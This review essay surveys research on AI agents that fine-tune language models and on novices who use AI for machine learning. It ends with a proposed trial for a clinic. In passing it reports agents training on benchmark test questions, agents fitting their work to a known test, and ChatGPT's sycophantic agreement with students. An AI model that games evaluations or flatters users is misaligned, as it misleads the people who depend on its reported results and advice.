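Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, went further and wrote down how an experienced person does the job. They had seen capable agents make elementary mistakes, such as preparing data with the wrong chat template, the markers that separate a user's words from the model's. Their package, released in June 2026, consists mostly of plain English files, with a few scripts. The agent works in rounds, and each round has five steps:

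1. The agent lists the main problems from the previous round, picks one objective, and states what result would count as success.
2. It looks at how the benchmark presents its questions, then finds or writes training examples in the same form. It checks them for garbled text, duplicates and overlap with the test. If the examples are faulty it rebuilds them, and if the source was a bad choice it looks for another.
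3. It trains the model with LlamaFactory, a free library, instead of writing its own training code. It has to try a small run before a long one.
4. It runs the benchmark's real scoring script, reads 15 random answers beside the expected ones, and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the answer format.
5. It records the settings, the result and the next step in a log that later rounds can consult.

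The rule about small runs addresses the mistake that made Opus 4.5 lose nearly six hours on the programming job. Another rule lets the agent stop early only if the user has set a target and the model has reached it. Agents working alone often stop with hours left, so this rule may account for part of the gain, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it separately. A novice could type this rule without reading the rest of the guidance.

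With these instructions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.21% to 26.94% in Codex CLI and from 19.71% to 23.35% in OpenCode. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.13% to 19.58% in OpenCode. Yu and colleagues report no repeat runs, and GPT-5.4's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in *PostTrainBench*, so neither of GPT-5.4's gains would be convincing alone. The evidence is stronger because scores rose in all three comparisons and DeepSeek's gain was large.

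About 3.4 of the 3.7 points that GPT-5.4 gained in Codex CLI came from two benchmarks. Function calling went from 74% to 97%, and the GPQA science questions from 22% to 29%. Some of the gain on GPQA may again come from the answer format. Yu and colleagues' analysis of the runs also suggests that much of the improvement came from matching the test's form. Choosing data similar to the benchmark improved the model in 8 of 26 attempts, changing the template in 7 of 31, and DPO and related methods in 1 of 35.

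Without the instructions, DeepSeek failed in a more basic way. In seven of its eight runs on function calling and GPQA, the final score was identical to the untrained model's, so the agent had probably failed to produce anything better. With the instructions, this happened in four of the eight. Much of the benefit for a weak agent was that it more often finished with a working model.

GPT-5.4, guided by AutoTrainess, also trained two of the four base models to score 100% on the function-calling benchmark. Agents had previously mistaken that benchmark's test questions for training data. Yu and colleagues forbid the use of test questions and make the agent check for overlap with them, but they don't describe an independent audit of the finished runs.

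### Removing parts of the instructions

To find out which instructions mattered, Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time and reran GPT-5.4 on the Qwen3-4B jobs. The agent scored 32.6 with the full instructions and 26.7 with none. It scored 29.1 without the instructions on data, 24.1 without those on logging and planning, 24.0 without those on evaluation, and 20.2 without those on training.

Three of the four incomplete versions therefore did worse than no instructions. Yu and colleagues conclude that every part contributes, but the losses add up to 33 points, while the whole package gained only about 6. One possible explanation is that the steps refer to one another, so an agent whose instructions lack a step looks for files that were never made. The results could also be due to chance, since they cover one base model and apparently one run per job.

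The effect of the instructions is clearer in the rates of failed commands. With the full set of instructions, 7.6% of evaluation commands failed. That rose to 22.8% without the evaluation instructions and to 19.6% without logging and planning, because the agent lost track of which model it meant to test or which server was running. Removing the data instructions raised the failure rate in training from 7.2% to 12.7%, because malformed examples reached the training program. Experienced engineers avoid most of these errors by habit, and those habits are easy to write down as instructions.

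A novice who copies only the part that looks relevant could end up worse off. The rules also suit a particular setting. AutoTrainess permits only full fine-tuning for SFT, which is feasible for models of up to 4 billion parameters on a data-centre card. At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model like Erlangen's would need 128 GB, more than such a card holds. The clinic would have to delete the rule and know that it could. The rule isn't always right even on PostTrainBench. In one of Yu and colleagues' example runs on creative writing, the agent switched to LoRA to protect the model's existing style, and the score went up.

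### A library of papers and one change at a time

*TrainExplorer* is motivated by two other faults of unaided agents. They tend to stay with their first method, usually SFT, and adjust its details. They also change several things at once. If an agent adds data and changes the training settings in the same run, and the score rises three points, it can't tell which change to keep.

To address the first fault, the researchers assembled a library of more than 300 papers on training data and methods, chosen partly by citations and place of publication. Once, at the start, a planning agent reads an index of short summaries, opens the entries that look useful, and lists methods that suit the task, the model and the time available.

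Three more agents then work in a loop. The first picks an earlier experiment and proposes a single change to it, such as a new data source or a different training method. The second writes the code and runs it. The third compares the overall score and individual answers with those from the earlier experiment, and records what the change seems to have done. All four agents ran on GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code, within the usual ten hours.

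The table compares this system with GLM-5.2 in plain Claude Code and with Meta-Train, a simpler loop in which the agent proposes and tests ideas and can look up all its earlier attempts. Scores are percentages averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Claude Code alone | Meta-Train | TrainExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 26.6 | 25.0 | 30.9 |
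| HumanEval | 52.5 | 51.8 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 72.7 | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 27.0 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| BFCL | 47.9 | 70.8 | 92.0 |
| Overall | 31.70 | 32.86 | 39.02 |

An organised loop with good records added only about one point, while TrainExplorer added more than seven and improved all seven benchmarks. Function calling accounts for 3.3 of those points, and the other four came from tasks where progress is harder. This gain is better evidence that guidance helps than AutoTrainess's result with GPT-5.4, because it is larger and starts from a stronger agent. The researchers evaluated each final model three times, but those evaluations don't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

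They tested the two ideas separately on one base model, Qwen3-1.7B. The full system scored 37.77, compared with 32.51 without the planning stage and 34.22 without the rule of one change per experiment. Plain Claude Code had scored 33.03, so either idea alone added about a point at most, while the two together added nearly five. That makes some sense, because the agent needs both a varied set of methods to try and a way to tell which of them worked. But the result could also be luck, since they used only one small model and didn't repeat the searches.

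The agents' behaviour did change as intended. TrainExplorer changed its data source or training objective from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

### Choosing the best model on the test itself

All these scores are probably somewhat too high because of how the models were selected. *TrainExplorer* describes keeping the model with the highest benchmark score during the search, then measuring it again on the same questions. It mentions no separate validation set. PostTrainBench's rules allow this kind of selection.

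The AIME results show roughly how large the problem is. During the search, the best score was 33.3%, or 10 of 30 questions. When the researchers evaluated the selected models three times each, the highest average for any base model was 26.7%, or 8 of 30. Repeating the test reduces the effect of lucky answers, but a model may still score well because the questions happen to suit it.

Suppose an agent has 16 versions of a model that all guess on GPQA. Their true accuracy is 25%, but with 448 questions each measured score will typically be off by about two points, and the highest of the 16 scores will average about 28.6%. Retesting the top-scoring version on the same questions could reproduce its score exactly if it gives the same answers.

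AutoTrainess gives the agent even closer contact with the test. After every round, the agent reads test questions with their expected answers and plans new data around the failures. Yu and colleagues forbid it to build training data from the questions themselves, but *PostTrainBench* counted it as contamination when Opus 4.6 wrote examples aimed at its model's mistakes. Diagnosing a weakness is only slightly different from training for the test, and a guided agent has more chances to slip from one into the other. In the tests of separate instructions, GPT-5.4 went from training to evaluation 111 times with the full package and 86 times without it.

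Some of the measured benefit of guidance may therefore come from skill at adapting to a known test. Nobody has measured how much, although a simple way would be to score the finished models on new questions.

An agent can't improve a model without seeing some of its failures, so the clinic needs a second set of letters, separate from the hidden test letters, that the agent can consult as it works.

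### Tools for making training data

Instructions are of limited help if the agent has poor data. ANDES, a tool that *TrainExplorer* includes in its comparisons, generates varied training examples to the agent's specifications and a report on them, and the agent then adjusts its request. The older model GLM-4.7 scored 33.39% with ANDES, compared with 7.5% on its own in *PostTrainBench*.

That would be by far the largest effect of any kind of help, but the two scores come from different teams, and the scaffold may have differed too. GLM-4.7 had achieved almost nothing unaided, so any tool that got it to finish would have produced a large gain. The result also depends on which model writes the examples, because examples from a strong model can pass on skills that the agent lacks.

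Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, found that results depended on which model did the rewriting. They let Claude Code rewrite 10,000 training examples for a model that reads images, using one of three small models as the rewriting tool. After ten rounds, the average score was 34.1 with the best tool and 32.8 with the worst, barely above the 32.6 from filling in fixed templates.

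*TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a data tool with a more elaborate procedure. One agent, the Researcher, reads papers, looks for datasets and writes a plan. The Executor, a second agent, turns the plan into code and runs it on a cluster of graphics cards. A library of ready-made functions handles routine work such as removing duplicates and selecting examples by score. Each plan usually covers three to five versions of the training, and the system runs up to 20 rounds.

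To decide which earlier experiment to build on, TREX gives each one a value:

value = Q/N + c √(ln P / N)

Q is the total reward an experiment has earned, N is the number of times the search has visited it, P is the number of visits to the experiment it came from, and c sets how strongly the search favors less-visited experiments. Suppose P is 5 and c is 0.5. An experiment with four visits and an average reward of 0.6 gets a value of 0.92, while one with a single visit and a reward of 0.5 gets 1.13. The search picks the less-tested experiment, although its average reward is lower. An agent using this formula gives promising ideas a second chance more consistently than people do.

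### Ten practical tasks

Ma and colleagues tested TREX on FT-Bench, their own set of ten tasks, which include answering legal and financial questions, designing molecules, classifying cancer papers, and writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. They call the starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, their base model, but the version named in their plans is Qwen's instruct model. Most non-experts would want to improve a finished model at one job, so FT-Bench is closer to their needs than PostTrainBench is.

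TREX improved the model on all ten tasks, with either Gemini 3 Pro or the open model Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking as the Researcher. With Gemini, accuracy on computer science questions rose only from 53.2% to 58.1%, while the score for classifying cancer papers rose from 0.462 to 0.897. Tasks with training data were generally easier, which is encouraging for a clinic with thousands of letters.

The clinical notes are the closest match to those letters. With 335 training examples, TREX raised the ROUGE score from 0.205 to 0.502 using Gemini, but only to 0.260 using the Qwen model. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.240 without tuning. The tuned model has only 1.7 billion parameters and probably doesn't write notes twice as good, even though its score is twice as high. It probably learned mostly how these particular notes look, which helps it match a house style but doesn't stop it from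 reporting examinations that never happened.

Even with all this support, most experiments did not help. After the opening round, TREX with Gemini made 200 attempts across the ten tasks and completed 173, of which 38 improved on what it had. With the Qwen model as Researcher, it completed 147, of which 17 were improvements. It is normal for a novice's first attempt to make the model worse, and an agent that keeps trying at little cost has an advantage over a person who gives up.

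Ma and colleagues also compare TREX with human experts, but the starting models differ. In finance, for example, TREX gained 0.205 on its small model, while a team of experts gained 0.207 on a 32-billion-parameter model, which presumably had less room to improve. They report the best result from up to 20 rounds without saying which questions they used to pick it, and for three of the ten tasks they list only test questions.

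TREX doesn't directly test guidance either, because no plain agent attempted the same tasks, but Ma and colleagues did remove individual features on two tasks. Without the data library, the gains were much smaller and faulty data sometimes interrupted training. Results were also worse when the agent couldn't examine the model's mistakes. Both findings are consistent with the AutoTrainess results.

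### Carrying out a procedure and devising one

An agent may follow a method reliably without being able to come up with a good one. Kang and colleagues separated these skills by fixing everything except the training data. The agent chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A program then trained and tested the model, and the agent could revise its choice over ten rounds. The model's average score on eight benchmarks was 28.8 before training, 31.9 after training on a random choice of examples, and 37.1 after training on the whole pool.

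The agents carried out the work reliably, with fewer than ten of more than 500 rounds crashing because of an agent's mistake. Claude Code running Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 with no advice on method, about the same as the best published selection method that Kang and colleagues tried, which scored 33.6.

In a typical session, Claude Code balanced the sources of the data in its first round and then spent most of the remaining rounds adjusting the proportions. Kang and colleagues tried four kinds of guidance to make it more inventive, running three sessions with each. They either gave the agent a list of possible strategies, gave it summaries of research papers to use if it wished, required it to justify each change with evidence, or required it to adapt a published method in every round. Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent, labelled every round, including whether it tried a new kind of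 method and whether it was a shallow adjustment with a weak rationale.

| Guidance | Average score | Best score | New kind of method | Shallow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Must justify changes | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Must adapt a paper | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

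Optional advice changed little. The agent mentioned more sophisticated methods in its notes but usually kept adjusting proportions. Requiring it to adapt methods from papers produced the best single result, 34.9, which beat two published methods that used ten times as many examples. For that result, the agent chose examples that were difficult for the model, then dropped the most difficult ones because they were likely to be faulty.

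That procedure was also the least reliable. Its worst session scored 32.6, about the same as the best of ten random choices, and its average was only 0.3 points above the score with no guidance. It is useful for someone who can run several sessions and keep the best, but a clinic that runs only one might gain nothing.

Results got worse when the agent had to justify every change, even though its notes improved. The share of rounds labeled as shallow adjustments fell from 47% to 9%, while the average score dropped by 0.8 points. The labels partly measure whether the agent followed the instruction, since an agent that has to cite evidence will cite some. A novice who can't judge the technical choices might ask an agent to explain each one, and would then get sensible explanations but a worse model.

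Kang and colleagues' experiments cover models that read images. Each procedure combines several requirements, so it isn't clear which ones helped or hurt. But the difference between carrying out a known method and devising a new one matters for the clinic, because fine-tuning a model on letters doesn't require a new method, and agents already carry out known ones dependably. TrainExplorer's library and the requirement to adapt papers mainly help with hard problems where the obvious method has stopped working.

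### Expertise written down for others

The packages that helped most contain a lot of human expertise. Experienced people wrote AutoTrainess's rules, and researchers ran the experiments in TrainExplorer's 300 papers. That knowledge is still needed, but one group can now supply it to everyone. AutoTrainess's files are public, and an agent can read them even if the user can't understand them. The TrainExplorer and TREX teams say they will release their code.

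Better models may make some guidance unnecessary. GPT-5.4 scored 26.94% with AutoTrainess, and the later GPT-5.5 scored 27.23% without guidance, according to the public results that *TrainExplorer* reproduces. The two teams' set-ups weren't identical, but AutoTrainess's instructions seem to have helped about as much as moving to the newer model. Guidance can still help stronger models, since GLM-5.2 was stronger than either and gained seven points from TrainExplorer.

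None of the packages supplies the goal. AutoTrainess requires the agent to establish the target and the evaluation method before training, and PostTrainBench provides a finished scoring program. TREX also receives a description of the task, the test data and the measure of success. Researchers prepared all of these materials, and none of the teams gave their package to a non-expert with a goal of their own. A clinic that downloaded AutoTrainess would get sound advice on templates and trial runs, but if its goal were letters its doctors would sign, the agent would have no benchmark to inspect until someone turned that goal into a test.

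Someone could write that part down too, at least for one kind of document. For example, a hospital's data team could prepare a test for physicians' letters that includes cases where the table omits the patient's decision and checks the drafts for examinations that never took place. Each department could then reuse the test with its own letters, and its physicians would only have to judge the drafts.

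## Studies of novices using AI for machine learning

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which non-experts fine-tune the same language model, some with an AI helper and others with only documentation. Such a trial would be the best evidence on this question. Participants in the existing studies train simpler models, repair code or analyse data, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

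Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closest in *UniAutoML*. They built a system that takes requests in plain language and tested it on 25 people, including 15 computer science students and two AI researchers. The tasks included fine-tuning language models. A user named a ready-made configuration and a place to save the result, and the software did the rest. The participants also used AutoGluon, an established tool for automating machine learning, but it couldn't fine-tune language models, so the study has no comparison for the one task that matters here. Guo and colleagues measured time, attempts, workload and ease of use, but not the quality of the tuned models. They claim an improvement on all four measures, but on three of them one of the two statistical tests gave a p-value above 0.3, which is no evidence of a difference.

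Tools without an AI helper can also simplify training. *AdapterHub Playground* (2021) describes an application for training adapters on a few examples. Most people in its usability study had only a basic understanding of machine learning, and 54% could imagine using it in their research.

### A plain-language interface for automated machine learning

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses a model and its settings for a given task. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, tested whether people do better when they can describe the task in plain language. Fifteen people each did two tasks, sorting images into ten categories and sorting short texts into positive and negative. They did each task once through a web interface run by language models and once in a programming notebook with AutoGluon. The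 order was random, and each task had a 30-minute limit.

| | Plain-language interface | AutoGluon in a notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the image job | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Finished the text job | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time, images | 8.5 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| Average time, text | 7.2 minutes | 15.8 minutes |
| Average accuracy | 93.3% | 69.9% |

According to Yao and colleagues, accuracy improved most for people who rated their expertise below 3 out of 5, and less for those with over five years of programming, but they give no figures for either group. Such figures would have meant little anyway, because only four of the 15 participants were beginners in Python. Four were AI engineers, four were other engineers and one was a data scientist. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results look better. The user study for *AutoM3L* (2024), the framework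 behind their interface, has the same problem, since ten of its 20 participants were AI researchers.

The comparison also favoured the interface. AutoGluon required people to write code, so the study can't separate the benefit of a language model from the benefit of not having to program. A simple form with menus might have worked as well. For the text job, the interface used a model already fine-tuned on the dataset the test sentences came from. Participants could therefore finish that job without training anything, and the model's training data may have included the answers.

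Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The average accuracy and the share of participants who did better with the interface are both 93.34%, which looks like a mix-up. According to the text, the interface eliminated syntax errors, but a table lists 2.1 per session.

The results support the narrow claim that people who mostly know how to program finish standard classification jobs faster when they don't have to write code. But when one participant asked for a rotation, a colour change and speckled noise in the training images, the system applied the rotation and replaced the other two with something generic. An engineer would probably spot that in the code, but a physician who had asked for letters without invented decisions might not find out until the letters were wrong.

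### Turning a goal into training data

In *DuetML*, Kawabe and Sugano (2024) ran a slightly smaller study, with the advantages of random assignment and real novices. Twelve people with no machine learning experience trained an image classifier. Six each had two GPT-4o helpers, one that answered questions and one that offered unprompted advice about once a minute. The other six used the same software without helpers.

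The task was to sort pictures of objects by how people use them. A beginner's natural mistake is to create categories such as "hammer" and "hat" instead of "held in the hand" and "worn on the body". Five machine-learning practitioners rated the results from −2 to 2. The group with helpers averaged 0.7 on whether the category names expressed use, and the other group averaged −0.6. The group with helpers also scored higher on four other ratings, but by smaller margins that could be due to chance.

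The reported p-value for the category names, 0.002, overstates the strength of the result because it counts every practitioner's rating as separate evidence, although only six people in each group produced the work. Kawabe and Sugano also judged the training data, not the accuracy of the finished classifiers. Still, their study is the best indication that an AI can help with the part of the job the clinic finds hardest, turning "letters our doctors would sign" into data.

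Participants with helpers generally found the advice accurate and useful. But both groups gave similar ratings when asked whether their model met the requirements and whether their data was suitable. The novices' ratings of their own work would not, on their own, have shown the difference that the practitioners saw.

### Leading the model and being led by it

An AI helper can also give a novice confidence in the wrong answer. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight university students with some basic knowledge, such as from an introductory course, an hour to repair a machine-learning program using ChatGPT with the small model GPT-4o mini. The program predicted whether a person had a high income, and the researchers had built three problems into it. Its model was complex enough to memorise the training data, the program split the data into training and test sets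 without shuffling it, and one of the two outcomes was much rarer than the other.

Every student tried to fix at least one problem, and two fixed all three. The researchers measured each program's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more of the high earners with fewer false alarms. The faulty program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' final programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one was worse than the original.

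Bo and colleagues distinguish between students leading ChatGPT and being led by it. A student who led had an idea about the fault and asked something specific, such as which settings matter most for this type of model. A student who was led asked what was wrong with the code and followed the reply. Four of the five best performers led in at least half of their exchanges. Students who were led were more likely to accept bad advice, while those who led were more likely to ignore good advice.

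When students asked for code to standardise the data, ChatGPT supplied it without mentioning that this type of model doesn't need that step. When they asked open questions, the reply could list more than ten possible fixes, and they couldn't tell which ones mattered. Several students also didn't know whether to watch the score on the training data or the score on the test data. The same confusion can make a useless fine-tuned model look good.

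Scores on a five-question quiz taken beforehand had a correlation of 0.93 with the final scores, while the students' ratings of their own experience did not predict them. With only eight students, that figure is unreliable. Taking the lead may also reflect prior knowledge more than it causes success, in which case telling novices to take charge would achieve little. Every student used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how much it helped.

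Bo and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's agreeableness partly to RLHF. Training on human preferences can teach a model to agree with its user's beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. Bo and colleagues saw no extreme cases and did not compare ChatGPT with a model trained without RLHF. But if they are right, RLHF has made AI assistants easier for novices to talk to but less likely to tell them that they are asking for the wrong thing.

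### Whether AI closes the experience gap

Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 students through a graduate course in data science for product managers. Their backgrounds ranged from journalism and music to computer science. In an opening exercise, each student did some tasks with Google's Gemini and some without, with about 15 minutes for each. Students with more technical experience scored higher without Gemini, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used it.

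The students then had two weeks for each of four assignments, including one to build and compare machine-learning models, and everyone could use Gemini throughout. Students with more technical experience again did better, with each additional unit on the researchers' scale associated with a grade about six points higher. Familiarity with language models and communication skill did not predict grades.

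There is only weak evidence that AI helps novices most when time is short. A gap that is significant in one condition but not in the other may still be of similar size in both, especially with so few students. The assignments had no group without Gemini, so they can't show whether it narrowed or widened the gap. But experience still mattered when students had free access to an AI.

Recordings and logs help explain why. Gemini often wrote code with the wrong column name because it couldn't see the data. One experienced student looked up the real name and typed it in. A novice told Gemini not to use columns that didn't exist, pasted in the error, rephrased the request and eventually gave up. The novice didn't know what Gemini had access to, and even someone who knows their own data well could easily not know that. An agent could have opened the file and found the column names itself.

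Checking the AI's work was harder to teach than prompting. The students wrote clearer prompts after a 90-minute demonstration and with more time to work, but they still took fewer than half of their opportunities to have Gemini criticise a result, explain code or explain an error. These proportions are rough, because a language model labelled the logs and was right in about 75% of the cases that a researcher checked.

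### Novices who use coding agents

Those studies used chat assistants or assistants built into a notebook. Coding agents seem to help novices more, at least in ordinary programming. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts with agents did, but understood it less well. Compared with people working alone, agent users were more accurate on the first task but did much worse on questions about their own code, and they had little advantage when they had to extend it without the agent.

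It may be acceptable for a clinic not to understand the training script, since the agent will still be available next month. Not understanding the test is more serious, because a letter can get a high ROUGE score and still be wrong, and someone has to remember this when the agent reports a high score.

Accepting an AI's work unchanged is not always a mistake. *AgentForge* (2026) had novices practise software repair with an optional AI coach. The average score was 94.6 for work they took from the coach unchanged, 79.1 for work they revised, and 58.0 for work done without the coach. The novices chose when to ask for help, so the difference may partly reflect which steps they asked about. But someone who knows less than the coach can easily make a good answer worse by revising it. Bo and colleagues' students would also have lost some good fixes if they had followed advice to always question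 the AI. A better rule is to leave the technical choices to the AI and test the result.

### From one example to a general test

Testing the result also takes skill. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes where novices failed at it in a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. A notebook tutorial taught the students to use logit lens, which shows the word a language model would output if its calculations stopped partway through. Each student then explored their own question on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

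The students had no trouble thinking of questions. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear inside the model before it answers, and gave it the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model gave a different ending. Nine of the ten students who completed this part found something that looked interesting.

The students struggled to go further. The one with the pilot prompt didn't know how to draw a firm conclusion about the model in general. That would take many prompts that differ in one respect and a rule for counting the results. Another generated so many variants that there were too many graphs to read. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was designing the experiment, not the technique itself. The students also had to work through Python functions, which a coding agent could have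 done for them.

The workshop involved no fine-tuning, but the clinic's physicians would face the same step. They can tell from one letter that an examination never took place, but to estimate how often the model invents examinations, they need many cases. If ten letters out of ten are correct, the true share of faulty letters could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that error rate produces ten good letters in a row 5% of the time. With 50 correct letters out of 50, the limit falls to about 6%. An agent could explain this, but a novice may not think to ask.

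Even describing what one wants takes practice. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, had 18 people, most of them data journalists, make interactive maps. They recruited equal numbers of experienced programmers and near-beginners. When participants could use either menus and buttons or written requests, they made only 6.14% of their changes by writing. A written request required them to recall what was possible and describe it, rather than recognise the right option in a menu. They mostly wrote requests when they had to repeat a tedious change many times or couldn't find the right button.

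The preference for buttons is evidence against the idea that a text box removes the need for training. It doesn't prove that plain language is harder to learn, and there are fewer good buttons for fine-tuning than for map-making. A form could include a question about what the letter should contain when the table omits the patient's decision, whereas with an empty box the physician would have to think of that question.

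### Why benchmark results may not carry over

The clearest warning against reading too much into benchmarks is a randomised trial in biology, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with mid-2025 language models and some without. The success rate was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them.

A novice using a model has to define the problem, which a benchmark's organisers do in advance, then pick out the useful part of the answer, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. Failing at any of these steps can cancel the benefit of the model's knowledge. Bo and colleagues' students had studied the subject but still failed to pick out the useful parts of answers and to notice when something had gone wrong.

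The trial can't rule out that the models helped. Almost everyone failed, so a trial of this size could detect only a very large benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four successes in one and five in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

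Fine-tuning is also easier for a novice to hand over to AI than laboratory work. An agent can run every step of a training job, read the errors and try again, but a language model can't do the physical steps of an experiment. I expect a novice with a current agent to do considerably better at fine-tuning than Hong and colleagues' participants did in the laboratory. The likely remaining failures are asking for the wrong thing and accepting a bad result.

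### A trial that would answer the question

A fine-tuning trial could use the clinic's job. The participants would be physicians or medical secretaries who have never trained a model. Since self-rated experience predicted so little in Bo and colleagues' study, the organisers should use a short quiz to measure prior knowledge, and balance the groups on it and on programming experience. They would then assign people at random to one of three groups:

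1. documentation and ordinary web search, with no AI help;
2. a chat assistant, with the participant running the code;
3. an agent that the participant directs.

Every participant would get the same instruct model, the same computing budget and one working week. They would also get about 1,500 invented patient tables with matching letters, since real ones would breach privacy. Some of the data should have realistic faults, including duplicates, letters attached to the wrong patient, and decisions that appear in the letter but not in the table. The organisers would state the goal only as letters that a doctor would sign. They would not supply a scoring program, because the trial needs to test whether participants can turn that goal into a score.

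Alongside the three groups, the organisers should have the same agent work alone about 50 times from a one-line instruction. That would show whether a novice's involvement improves or harms the result. One run would not be enough, because an agent's results vary a lot between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 312 runs on one prediction task, 52 for each pairing of three agents with two models. Upgrading the model changed the result about as much as running the agent again.

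The main outcome should be the share of participants whose model writes better letters than the original instruct model with a careful prompt, without adding factual errors. Comparing with an unprompted model would make success too easy and hide the cases where fine-tuning was a waste of time. Before seeing any scores, each participant should also say whether the clinic should use their model. These answers would measure how often participants rely on the AI so much that they recommend a model that describes examinations that never happened.

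Physicians outside the trial would score the letters by comparing those written for 100 new patients. These cases would be kept from the participants and their agents beforehand, because agents readily train on test questions. The physicians would see the letters in random order, without knowing which group or model produced them. Two physicians should rate each letter, and a checklist should cover the facts in the table. The analysis would combine all the ratings into one result per participant, to avoid overstating certainty as Kawabe and Sugano's comparison did.

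The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates to tell apart, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 20% from 40% takes about 80 people per group, or 240 in all. To tell 5% from 10% takes more than 430 per group. A pilot should therefore make sure that the job is neither so hard that nearly everyone fails nor so easy that nearly everyone succeeds.

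Such a trial would measure how much the helpers help, but not how much RLHF contributes to them. Its results would also go out of date quickly, as those of Hong and colleagues did. But the whole trial would take place on a computer, so the organisers could reuse the patients, the checklist and the scoring physicians, and repeat the agent group with 80 new people whenever a much better model came out.

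## Fine-tuning in practice

Nobody has run such a trial, but people have fine-tuned open models for years, and many publish the results. The largest collection is on Hugging Face's website. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counts 13 million users and more than two million public models there in 2025. Researchers have used the site's records to study which models people make and download, but the records contain very little about the people who make them.

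### How many models people have derived

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped how 1.86 million models on the site descend from one another. They found 191,072 recorded links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, about one for every ten models. The real number is higher because some uploaders don't record the parent and the count excludes adapters. The site hosts "hundreds of thousands" of LoRA adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026).

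Counts of "derivatives" can mix fine-tuning with easier work, such as compressing a model to run on smaller hardware. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, of which five were fine-tuned models and 13 were compressed copies.

The most recent figures are for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. In a summer 2026 report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day throughout the first seven months of the year. PostTrainBench scores rose sharply over the same months. If better agents had already brought large numbers of newcomers to fine-tuning, the daily figure would probably have risen too. The steady rate is only weak evidence against such an influx, since newcomers may start from other models, and some, such as a clinic that trains on patients' letters, have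 good reason not to publish the result.

### Individuals, LoRA and downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The table shows the percentage of downloads that went to models with each characteristic.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by an unaffiliated user | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
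| Made by a company | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Uses LoRA or a similar method | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Compressed | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |

Individuals' share more than doubled, but most of the rise came in 2023, before agents could run a training job. Longpre and colleagues link the rise to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, for which thousands of people made adapters that imitate artistic styles. They credit LoRA with making it much easier to take part. Individuals' share barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while AI assistants improved.

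These are also shares of downloads, so a few popular files can count for more than thousands of obscure ones. By one of Longpre and colleagues' measures, one user, Bingsu, accounts for 5.3% of all downloads since 2020. Nearly all of that comes from two image-recognition files, one of which appears from its name to be a copy of someone else's model.

LoRA's share depends heavily on what one counts. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) maps about 63,000 models on the site and reports that most generative models use adapters such as LoRA, while classifiers are almost always fully fine-tuned. The 8.8% in the table is much lower because it measures downloads, and because Longpre and colleagues recorded training methods only for the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most popular in a given week. Some LoRA models may also look fully fine-tuned, since their makers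 can merge the adapter into the original weights before uploading.

RLHF's share of downloads rose from 0.1% to 4.1%. This figure includes the instruct models that large companies release, so the rise doesn't mean individuals have taken up RLHF.

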